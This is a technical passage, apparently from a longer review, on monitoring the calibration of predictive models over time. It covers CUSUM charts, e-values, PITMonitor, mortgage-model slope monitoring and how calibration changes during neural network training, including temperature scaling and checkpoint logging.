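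Trying several bin rules on the same data is another form of repeated testing. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the usual grouped test in medicine, adds up the squared results from all the groups. Ebrahim applied it to a readmission model for 34,993 patients with diabetes. With ten groups, it rejected the hypothesis of good calibration (p = 0.041), but with twenty or more it did not (p = 0.10 to 0.50). Ebrahim's own test rejected the hypothesis at every number of groups.

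A few wrong records can also cause an alarm. In another experiment on this cohort, Ebrahim generated outcomes from the model itself, so the model was correct by construction, and then quadrupled the number of previous hospital admissions for 100 patients. Most had none, so only about twelve of the 34,994 records changed. Stukel's test, which weights each patient separately, then raised a false alarm in 45% of runs. The grouped test, with ten groups, raised one in about 5%, because an odd record has little influence among thousands of others. An analyst who has the logged inputs can look for such records before blaming an update.

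With this many patients, a real change can also be too small to matter. When Ebrahim tested the readmission model on the other half of the cohort, it failed the standard calibration tests, but its predictions were off by less than one percentage point for nine in ten patients.

### Dynamic calibration curves

In 2020 Sharon Davis, who led the kidney-injury study, and her colleagues published a monitor that maintains a calibration curve, which maps the model's prediction to an estimate of the true risk. When each patient's outcome arrives, a step of stochastic gradient descent moves the curve slightly towards it, so earlier patients gradually lose influence. The distance between the curve and the model's prediction is a running estimate of miscalibration.

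The monitor uses an adaptive window to detect when that estimate has risen. The window grows while its older and newer parts are similar. When the newer part shows clearly more miscalibration, the monitor raises an alarm and drops the older part. Data from the patients left in the window could be used to refit the model. In simulations, most of these patients came from after the change.

Davis and colleagues designed this method for both regression and machine learning models, and a calibration curve needs only predictions and outcomes, although Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) say in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the method works only for logistic regression. Its weaker point is false alarms, because standard adaptive windows limit the false-alarm rate only within one window, and a long record contains many windows.

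### The calibration CUSUM chart

Franck and colleagues adapt the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a quality-control tool from the 1950s for catching small, lasting shifts. The analyst first chooses a departure from calibration that would be important to catch. It has two parameters, $\delta$, which multiplies the odds, and $\gamma$, which multiplies the log-odds, so $\ln\delta$ and $\gamma$ play the roles of the calibration intercept and slope. Each new outcome then changes the chart as follows:

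$$W_t = \ln\frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{chosen departure})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{stated confidence})}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+W_t)$$

For example, suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and the analyst wants to know if the true odds of a right answer have halved from 4 to 2, which would mean 67% of answers are right. A right answer lowers the chart by 0.18 and a wrong one raises it by 0.51. If the system is calibrated, the average step is −0.04, so the chart keeps falling back to zero. If the true rate is 67%, the average step is +0.05 and the chart climbs.

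To set the alarm limit at each step, software simulates thousands of charts whose outcomes follow the stated confidences, discards those that have already raised an alarm, and picks the limit that a fixed share of the rest exceed. With a share of 0.5%, a false alarm should come about once every 200 steps. In tests by Franck and colleagues, the average wait was 205 to 234 steps. When they doubled the true odds, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 steps with one prediction per step, and after 20 with three.

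They also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or planes. After recalibration, the chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images, which were all of familiar kinds. From image 3,501 on, half the images showed birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. This change was easy to detect because the new images arrived suddenly and in large numbers.

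Charts designed to detect higher odds or a lower slope caught the change, while those designed to detect lower odds or a higher slope missed it. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect therefore has to run several charts, which adds to the false alarms.

### E-values

A CUSUM chart of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm even if calibration never changes, because each step carries a small risk of one. Methods based on e-values limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from new data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is usually explained as the return on a one-unit bet against the hypothesis at fair or unfavourable odds.

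We can turn the CUSUM example into such a bet. A gambler who suspects overconfidence starts with one unit of money. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.833, and each wrong one by 1.667. If answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 1.667 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If ten of twenty answers are wrong, the stake grows to 26.7 units.

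By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever multiplying the stake by $1/\alpha$ in such a game is at most $\alpha$. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone looks. The running product of e-values is called an e-process.

The lifetime guarantee makes late changes harder to catch. After 100 answers, of which the expected 80 are right, the gambler's stake has shrunk to 0.013, and after a later change it has to grow from there to reach 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this problem because it never goes below zero, but it doesn't provide the lifetime guarantee.

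In 2023, Sebastian Arnold, Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel developed e-values for testing whether forecasts are calibrated. In 2024, Henzi, Ziegel and two colleagues published a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test based on e-values and applied it to credit data. Because these methods test for calibration rather than for a change in it, they will raise an alarm, once enough outcomes arrive, about a system that has been overconfident by the same amount since its first day.

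### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes PITMonitor, which uses e-values to test only for change. It starts from the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred:

$$U_t = \hat F_t(Y_t)$$

Suppose a forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with mean 20°C and standard deviation 2°C. If the temperature turns out to be 22°C, one standard deviation above the mean, then $U = 0.84$. Over many days, a calibrated forecaster's values of $U$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are too narrow, $U$ is too often near 0 or 1, and if they are too low, $U$ is too often near 1.

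Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel test whether this spread is even. PITMonitor tests whether it stays the same, whatever its shape, in four steps:

1. It ranks the new $U_t$ among all values so far and calculates $p_t=(R_t-1+V_t)/t$, where $R_t$ is the rank and $V_t$ a random number between 0 and 1. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, so $p_t$ is uniform.
2. It keeps a histogram of past values of $p$ in $B$ bins, with one imaginary value in each bin at the start. The e-value $e_t$ is $B$ times the share of the histogram in the bin where $p_t$ falls. This is a bet that new values will land where earlier ones did.
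3. It updates the total evidence as $M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t)$, with $M_0=0$ and $w_t=1/(t(t+1))$.
4. It raises an alarm when $M_t\ge 1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$.

The recursion handles the unknown date of the change by, in effect, dividing one unit of money among gamblers who start at different times. The gambler who starts at time $t$ gets a share $w_t$. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. At each step a new gambler joins, and the same e-value multiplies the money of everyone who has joined. Late starters haven't lost anything during the quiet years, but their stakes are small. The total, including the shares of gamblers who have yet to start, is a fair game with a starting stake of 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$ over any length of time.

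After an alarm at time $T$, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. For every possible date, it computes a Bayes factor that measures the evidence that the later values of $p$ follow some unknown pattern across the bins rather than being uniform. The estimated changepoint is the date with the largest Bayes factor.

Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams from a standard regression benchmark, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. In the sudden and gradual scenarios, the change affected all the input variables. In the local scenario, it began in part of the input space and spread in three steps. The table compares PITMonitor with three of the seven detectors in the same test, all run at their default settings. ADWIN is an adaptive-window method.

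| Detector | False alarms before the change | Sudden: detected, mean delay | Gradual: detected, mean delay | Local: detected, mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm, but ADWIN was faster in all three scenarios and had fewer false alarms. ADWIN's false alarm rate holds only for this benchmark and a quiet period of 2,500 cases, while PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long it runs. The other detectors rely on prediction errors, so they could miss a model that becomes overconfident while its errors stay the same.

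PITMonitor's estimate of when the change occurred was off by 1.2 cases on average in the sudden scenario and 6.8 in the gradual one. In the local scenario it was off by 1,839, because the method picks out the strongest phase of a change, which came last in that scenario.

PITMonitor tests only for change, so it does not detect stable miscalibration, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. The signal also fades, because values from after the change join the pool used for ranking and eventually look normal. Farran warns that a change after a long quiet period may therefore go unnoticed. A change in the questions users ask can also change the distribution of $U$ without changing the calibration curve, if the system is miscalibrated only at some levels of confidence. The system in the first worked example was overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6, so this would happen if users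 started asking more of the questions it answers at 0.9.

### A mortgage model retrained every January

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied monitors of this kind to 1.3 million American mortgages, using 1999 to 2025 records from Freddie Mac, which buys home loans from lenders. The models predict whether a borrower will pay off a loan early in a given month. Xu retrained one model every January on the previous ten years of data and compared it with frozen versions that kept a particular year's scoring rule. Each month's test used 20,000 loans. Xu developed the method on data from 2004 to 2015 and held back January 2016 to August 2025 for a final test.

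When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once and every model predicts too few early repayments. This changes the overall calibration level, but loans with higher scores may still be more likely to be repaid early, by the same factor as before. Xu separates relative risk from the overall level by taking the month's number of early repayments as given and testing only which loans were repaid.

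With two loans, the algebra is short. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be their predicted log-odds, $a$ the calibration intercept and $b$ the slope. If exactly one of them ends early, the probability that it was the first is

$$\frac{e^{a+b\theta_1}}{e^{a+b\theta_1}+e^{a+b\theta_2}}=\frac{e^{b\theta_1}}{e^{b\theta_1}+e^{b\theta_2}}$$

Suppose two loans have predicted repayment probabilities of 2% and 1%, and exactly one of them is repaid. The probability that it was the 2% loan is 67% if the calibration slope is 1 and 59% if the slope is 0.5. A refinancing wave that doubles every loan's odds of repayment changes neither figure, because the intercept cancels once the number of repayments is fixed. The same cancellation works for 20,000 loans and any number of repayments.

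If the intercept is held fixed, a change in level can look like a change in slope. Xu fitted monthly slopes with the intercept held at its original value. These slopes correlated at −0.96 with Xu's separate estimates of the intercept, and the correlation was the same in simulated data with a constant slope.

**Routine variation in AUROC.** Many lenders track AUROC every month and investigate when it falls. To measure how much it varies when the model's slope stays constant, Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of repayments but redrew at random which loans ended early, using a slope of 0.759, the value measured in 2001–2003. For the retrained model, this reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in AUROC during development (95% interval 57–100%) and 70% in the final test (48–100%). Most of the monthly ups and downs could therefore come from chance and from changes in the mix and number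 of loans. The share depends on the assumed slope. With a slope of 1 it was 90% in development, and for the model frozen in 2015 the simulated variance was 2.7 times the observed one. These figures therefore compare the observed variance with a benchmark and don't strictly separate noise from signal.

In development, however, constant-slope simulations reproduced only 38% of the variance in the monthly calibration slopes for the retrained model and 24% for the model frozen in 2003. So the relationship between scores and repayments probably did vary, and AUROC mostly did not reflect it.

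To detect a change in slope, Xu starts a new confidence sequence every month. This is a running interval that, if the true slope is constant, has a 95% chance of containing it in every month at once. Xu's method raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all the intervals started so far, because then either the slope has changed or at least one interval is wrong. About 6% of simulated 12-year runs with a constant slope had a false alarm.

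The retrained model's alarm in January 2005 signalled an increase. The interval started in August 2004 had an upper limit of 0.729, below the lower limit of 0.765 for the interval based on January alone. The model was also retrained that month, for the first time since monitoring began. Retraining can put a model's scores on a different scale, and when Xu doubled all the log-odds in one month as a test, the alarm came that same month. The model frozen in 2003 had no alarm in January 2005, and its alarm two months later signalled a decrease. The new model is therefore a more likely cause than the mortgage market, although the timing alone can't prove it.

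In the final test, the rule raised a downward alarm in April 2018 for the model frozen in 2015. An additional run for the retrained model raised an upward alarm in August 2019, which was not a retraining month. The evidence for a real change is weaker in this second case, because the average slope estimate was slightly lower after the alarm than before it.

Yearly retraining did not keep the overall level of the predictions right. A separate monitor for the intercept raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained and the frozen model. A third monitor, which tests whether the slope has fallen below a fixed limit of 0.646, raised no alarm for either. Xu made this monitor the main one only after seeing the results. The preregistered version had detected the frozen model's decline during development but missed the decline expected in the final test.

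### Choosing between the monitors

| Monitor | Raises an alarm for | Main assumptions | Fields to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic curve with adaptive window | Rising miscalibration | A curve flexible enough to follow the change | Confidence, outcome, order, learning rate |
| Calibration CUSUM | A chosen departure from stated confidence | Calibrated at the start; independent outcomes | Confidence, outcome, order, chosen departure |
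| E-values for calibration | Any lasting miscalibration the bets can exploit | Bets placed before the outcomes are known | Confidence, outcome, order, betting rule |
| PITMonitor | Any lasting change in the PIT | Independent PIT values with one distribution before the change | Full forecast distribution, outcome, order, random numbers |
| Xu's slope intervals | A change in slope | Straight calibration curve on the log-odds scale; independent loans within a month | All scores and outcomes for each month, retraining dates |

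Published delays are hard to compare because each method was tested on a different problem. Detection seems to take longer when a monitor separates slope from level. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, Xu's preregistered slope monitor took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in slope from 1 to 0.55. A CUSUM chart of the scores took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed. Larger samples shorten the delay a great deal. With a true slope of 0.9, Xu's interval took a median of 26 months to exclude 1 with 2,000 loans, and 2 months with 50,000.

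The assumptions sometimes fail in practice. Xu tested whether the calibration curve was straight in each of the 144 development months. For the retrained model, Xu rejected a straight curve in 16 of those months, about twice as many as chance would produce.

All these monitors have to wait for outcomes, and they can go wrong if some outcomes arrive sooner than others. In a model that predicts death within 30 days, a death may enter the record the next day, but survival can be confirmed only after 30 days. If a monitor processed outcomes as they arrived, the proportion of deaths would be too high at first and would trigger a false alarm. The analyst should wait until 30 days have passed for all of a given day's patients, then process them together. Xu's method also needs complete months, because it conditions on the total number of events.

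PITMonitor and the CUSUM chart also use random numbers. PITMonitor uses them to turn whole-number ranks into evenly spread values of $p$, and the CUSUM chart uses them to set its limits. If the log leaves out the random seed, a second analyst with the same data may get an alarm on a different day, or no alarm.

### The date of an alarm and the date of the change

An alarm is raised when the evidence of a change becomes strong enough, which is later than the change itself. In the image test by Franck and colleagues, the delay was about 30 images. In Farran's sudden scenario, it averaged 77 cases, but the changepoint estimate made after the alarm was off by only about one case. For a CUSUM chart, a common estimate of the change date is the last time the chart was at zero.

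Late outcomes lengthen the delay between a change and the alarm. Suppose a monitor for 30-day deaths raises an alarm on 30 June after processing all patients admitted up to 31 May, and the changepoint estimate is 10 May. An engineer who searched the update history around 30 June would examine the wrong updates. The search should centre on 10 May and include updates before and after it, because the estimate is imprecise and a gradual change has no single date.

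The log entry for an alarm should therefore record separately the date of the alarm, the date of the last forecast included, and the estimated date of the change with its uncertainty. It should also name the model version in use on each date. If the estimated date of the change is close to a model update, as in January 2005, the next step is to score the old version on the same cases.

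## How calibration moves during the training of a neural network

Versions of a model are easiest to compare while it is still in training. An engineer can save checkpoints at regular intervals and score each one on a probe set, a fixed collection of labelled examples that never enters training. If the scoring code also stays the same, any change in the calibration curve comes from the model's parameters.

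### Confidence can grow after accuracy levels off

The best-known case is a 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues followed in 2017 as it learned to sort small photographs into 100 classes. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the size of the training steps to a tenth, and both error and log loss improved at once. Log loss on unseen images then rose during the rest of training, while error fell from 29% to 27%.

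Training minimises log loss on the training images. Once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower that loss by raising its confidence. The extra confidence carries over to new images, where the network still makes mistakes, and log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A hypothetical two-class network shows the effect. It has the same error rates as the real one and assigns the same confidence to every answer.

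| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 29% | 27% |
| Confidence | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Log loss | 0.606 | 0.846 |
| Best temperature | 1.23 | 2.96 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.602 | 0.583 |

The last two rows refer to temperature scaling, the repair that Guo and colleagues proposed. A network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number $T$:

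$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The engineer keeps the network's parameters fixed and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. With two classes, $1/T$ is the calibration slope from the first section, fitted with the intercept held at 0.

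In the invented example, the later checkpoint has a much worse log loss than the earlier one before temperature scaling, but a better log loss after it. An engineer who logged only the raw loss would probably discard the later checkpoint.

Guo and colleagues tested five networks on the 100-class photographs. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs from 4.9–16.5% to 1.0–2.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters where temperature scaling fits one, overfitted the small validation set and left all five networks worse calibrated than before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective repair after training.

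A single temperature can't fix a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) created this situation in simulated data with noisy labels. A training method that smooths predictions across similar inputs beat even the best temperature found by searching on the test set. When all the calibration errors had the same sign, temperature scaling did best.

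### Why calibration on the training data misleads

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split calibration error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE}-\text{training ECE}\bigr|$$

The second term is the calibration generalisation gap. In the experiments, ECE on the training set stayed close to zero throughout training, even while the network got many training images wrong. Nearly all the calibration error on new data therefore came from the gap.

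In one experiment, a network learned to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 training images. Early on, its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although test error was above 20%. By batch 992, the network was giving most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, and test ECE was rising while test error still fell. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and test ECE had almost reached the test error. If training continues long enough, a network of this kind ends up giving every answer a confidence of 1, and its ECE then equals its error rate.

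An auditor with only the training-set figures would have seen calibration improve while it got worse on new images. The same problem occurs if part of the probe set has leaked into the training data, because the network will look better calibrated than it is. The log should therefore identify the probe examples precisely enough for someone to search the training data for them.

Training-set scores are useful alongside test scores. Across several network designs, Carrell and colleagues found that the difference between test and training calibration error stayed below the difference between test and training classification error. A network with 2% training error and 10% test error should have a test ECE at most 8 percentage points above its training ECE. They present this as a pattern in their experiments, with exceptions, and not as a theorem.

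Repeated passes over the same data seem to affect calibration more than the length of training does. When Carrell and colleagues gave a network fresh images at every step, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. Language models also train on much of their pretraining text only once. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that recalibration lowered the loss of the public model Pythia-12B by 0.044%, and that of smaller Pythia models by less than 0.03%. These reductions are lower bounds on the calibration error, because a more flexible correction might lower the loss further.

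The difference in calibration between training and held-out data also appears outside image classification. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studies networks that model systems of atoms and estimate the noise in their own predictions. The calibration error of these noise estimates rose on held-out data from the first epoch, but not on the training set.

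### Curvature and margins

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for something in the training process that moves together with calibration. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and kept another 5,000 for validation. Throughout training they tracked ECE and curvature, which describes how sharply the loss bends when the parameters move in the steepest direction. (Their measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the loss's second derivatives.)

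They repeated this with five optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Gradient descent uses all the training data for each step, and stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch. AdamW adapts the step size for each parameter. Muon evens out the size of the update across directions. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, favours parameters where a small change would not raise the loss much. The table gives the correlation between ECE and curvature over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates.

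| Optimiser | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

On the training data, both quantities started low, rose together and then fell. On the test data, the correlation between them depended on the optimiser. With Muon, it varied so much between learning rates (standard deviation 0.28) that it is indistinguishable from zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) with Muon dropped almost to zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data.

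The rise in training ECE seems to conflict with Carrell and colleagues' finding that it stayed near zero throughout training. The networks and datasets were different. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so even a small rise in ECE can correlate strongly with curvature.

High correlations within a run are weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that rise and fall at about the same time will correlate. Morosini and colleagues therefore compared optimisers that affect curvature in different ways. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent, but its training ECE followed nearly the same path. Muon and BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, both had a much lower peak in training ECE without keeping curvature low everywhere, and BulkSGD's curvature sometimes reached the thousands. Low curvature alone therefore can't explain good calibration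 on the training set. Morosini and colleagues conclude that the directions an optimiser follows matter more than how flat the loss is where it ends up.

Studies of finished networks also conflict on how curvature relates to calibration. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, found that calibrated models typically had higher curvature than their comparison models. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that SAM counteracts overconfidence. Morosini and colleagues got a similar result on test data with a deeper network. With standard training, its ECE was 0.020 using SAM and between 0.061 and 0.081 using three other optimisers.

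Their explanation for the link on training data is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes:

$$m = z_y-\max_{j\ne y} z_j, \qquad \text{ECE}\;\le\;(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. The bound follows from scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The distance between that score and the confidence is at most the total probability the network gave to the wrong classes. Each wrong class has a logit at least $m$ below that of the correct class, so this total is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$. Averaging over examples gives the bound on ECE. The same average bounds the curvature, as long as small parameter changes can't move the logits too far. Both bounds shrink as margins on the training set grow.

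The exponential gives a lot of weight to a few examples with low margins. Suppose a ten-class network has a margin of 8 on 99 images and −2 on one. The mean margin is 7.9 and the bound is 0.67. If all 100 images had a margin of 7.9, the bound would be 0.003, about 200 times smaller. A log of average margins would show no difference. The log should keep the margin of every probe example, or at least the lowest few percentiles.

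The logged margin has to use the correct label. Many training scripts instead record the predicted margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The predicted margin grows when a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, while the true margin falls.

The bound is of little use on test data. A misclassified image has a negative margin, so its $e^{-m}$ is above 1. With ten classes, the bound therefore exceeds 1 whenever the error rate is above 11%, and ECE can never exceed 1. The deeper networks that Morosini and colleagues trained in the standard way got between 15% and 25% of test images wrong. For these networks, the bound helps to explain calibration on the training set but not on the test set.

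The idea still led to a useful training method, which adds terms to the loss that keep margins large when the input changes slightly. With Muon, the method cut test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. With SAM, where calibration was already good, the gain was only 0.003.

### A small language model, checkpoint by checkpoint

Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, tracked calibration while training GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for 3,000 steps with five random seeds. The training text came from Wikipedia, and news articles served as the out-of-distribution test. Durai divided each run into three phases and averaged the results:

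| Phase | Steps | ECE, Wikipedia text | ECE, news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50–1,500 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| II | 1,550–2,900 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| III | 2,950–3,000 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

Confidence rose between phases I and II in all five runs while calibration got worse. Durai concludes that engineers should avoid deploying checkpoints from phase II.

The increase on Wikipedia text is only 0.0009. Durai gives it as 23.4%, but the two averages imply about 18%. An error that small would hardly affect a user and could depend on the choice of bins. The change on news text, 0.007, is larger and more relevant to deployment.

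The phases are less informative than they look. Durai used the confidence curve to find the phase boundaries, so the rise in confidence from one phase to the next is partly a product of the method. Durai searched for the end of phase I only in the first half of training, and the boundary found, step 1,500, is the last step of that half. The boundary may therefore reflect the limit of the search rather than a change in how the model was learning. If the checkpoints were 50 steps apart, as the boundaries suggest, the final "plateau" contains only two checkpoints.

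Durai reports a p-value of about 0.00002 for the change on Wikipedia text, from a paired t-test over checkpoints. That test assumes independent differences, but successive checkpoints share nearly all their training, so their errors are similar. If neighbouring ECE values in a run have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 30 checkpoints is only about as precise as averaging two independent ones. The separate runs are better evidence. If calibration were equally likely to improve or worsen, all five runs would get worse by chance one time in 32. The direction of the change is therefore plausible for this model and dataset, but the p-value greatly overstates the certainty.

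Different checkpoints also get many of the same questions right. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied pretraining checkpoints of three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models learn common facts early and rarely forget them, so a confidence estimate can score well at every checkpoint just by recognising easy questions. To remove this advantage, the researchers selected questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong.

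Researchers tested the model Marin 8B on quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!*, using its probability of generating an answer as its confidence. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.886 on all questions but 0.760 on the selected ones. An analyst can make this comparison only if the log keeps each checkpoint's answer and confidence for every question.

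### Repair afterwards or change the training?

Guo and colleagues treat miscalibration as something to fix after training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) go further and recommend ignoring calibration when choosing a checkpoint, an approach they call "refine, then calibrate". Log loss, like the Brier score, is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Berta and colleagues show that refinement loss is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and calibration loss is the amount that the correction removes. They use temperature scaling to approximate this correction in practice.

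In the invented two-class example, calibration loss grows from 0.004 to 0.263 between the checkpoints, while refinement loss falls from 0.602 to 0.583. Berta and colleagues found that the two losses usually reach their minimums at different epochs in real training too. The checkpoint with the lowest total loss then minimises neither. They recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than the usual method, even when they applied temperature scaling to both. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but results on small ones were noisier.

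A linear classifier with two bell-shaped classes is a simple example of why calibration error and refinement can change separately. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the classifier separates the classes, and the vector's length determines the classifier's confidence. Training doesn't force the length to match how well the classes are separated. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this model it removes all the calibration error without changing refinement.

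Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, found similar effects on noisier data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with about 40% of the labels wrong, and the best temperature rose during training, a sign of growing overconfidence. On satellite photographs, which of two learning-rate schedules had the lower loss at epoch 50 depended on whether the researchers compared them before or after temperature scaling.

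Morosini and colleagues see calibration as a product of the training path, which engineers can influence by changing the optimiser or the loss. Their results show that these choices affect raw ECE. But they compared their method with two other training losses and not with temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the same error by fitting a single number. The results from Guo and colleagues support this, since temperature scaling brought five networks with very different raw ECEs to 2.3% or less. Berta and colleagues also cite a 2021 result that changing the training loss can improve calibration before this kind of correction but not after it. When new data resemble the validation set, the case for correcting calibration after training is therefore stronger than the case for changing the training.

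Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the data change. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested recent image models and found that three of them, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. But at the two most severe levels of image corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. A temperature that raises confidence to suit clear images raises it too much when accuracy drops.

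Underconfidence also makes ECE a poor guide to drift. As the images got worse, the recent models made more mistakes, but their ECE fell because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, which had been too low. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy would have shown a steady move from underconfidence towards overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues measured finished models, so their results can't show when the underconfidence appeared during training, or whether it came from the architecture, the pretraining or the regularisation.

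Logs from several runs could help settle the dispute. The runs should differ in one setting, such as the optimiser, and each version of that setting should be repeated with several random seeds. The engineer would measure calibration at every checkpoint before and after temperature scaling, both on ordinary held-out data and on a probe set that differs from the training data.

| Comparison | Favours repair afterwards | Favours changing the training |
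|---|---|---|
| ECE of two optimisers after temperature scaling | The difference disappears | A difference remains |
| The same on shifted data, with the temperature unchanged | The difference disappears | A difference remains |
| Loss after temperature scaling, late in a run | It keeps falling while raw loss rises | It rises too |

A rise in the last row would mean that the network is getting worse at telling cases apart, which adjusting the temperature cannot fix. The engineer could still choose an earlier checkpoint, so the rise would be a reason to change the training only if a different setup avoided it.

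The log should also include the fitted temperature at each checkpoint, since a value above 1 indicates overconfidence and a value below 1 indicates underconfidence. The engineer should fit the temperature on one half of the held-out data and compute the temperature-scaled model's scores on the other half, because scores on the data used for fitting look slightly too good. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) recommends plotting calibration error and refinement during training, because a rise in calibration error is a useful sign of overfitting.

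For small classifiers, the safest record is the full set of logits with the correct labels, from which an analyst can recompute every measure in this section except curvature. With 5,000 probe images, ten classes and 300 epochs, this takes about 60 megabytes. Storing full logits is harder for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 200 kilobytes for each predicted token, or 20 gigabytes per checkpoint for a probe text of 100,000 tokens. Storing only the probability of the chosen token saves space, but an analyst can't fit a temperature from that later, so the engineer has to fit it when scoring the checkpoint or keep the checkpoint.

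## Tracing a change in confidence to particular examples and updates

Calibration curves from successive checkpoints show when confidence changed during a run, but not which training examples changed it. To find those examples, an engineer also needs the model's confidence on each example over time and a record of what each update did to the parameters.

### Logs of single examples

Researchers first kept such logs to learn which training data matter. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked a network's answer on each training image each time it appeared in a batch. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network got an image wrong after getting it right the time before. These counts are lower bounds, because the network may have forgotten and relearned an image between checks. On CIFAR-10, the network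 learned 31.3% of the images and never forgot them in any of five runs. When the researchers gave random labels to 20% of the images, the network forgot the relabeled images most often.

A forgetting event records only a change from right to wrong. If confidence in a right answer climbs from 0.55 to 0.99, the count stays the same, although calibration may have changed a great deal. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead logged $p_{i,e}$, the probability that the model gave to the correct label of example $i$ after epoch $e$. They summarised $E$ epochs by the mean and the standard deviation:

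$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_{i,e}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_{i,e}-\hat\mu_i)^2}$$

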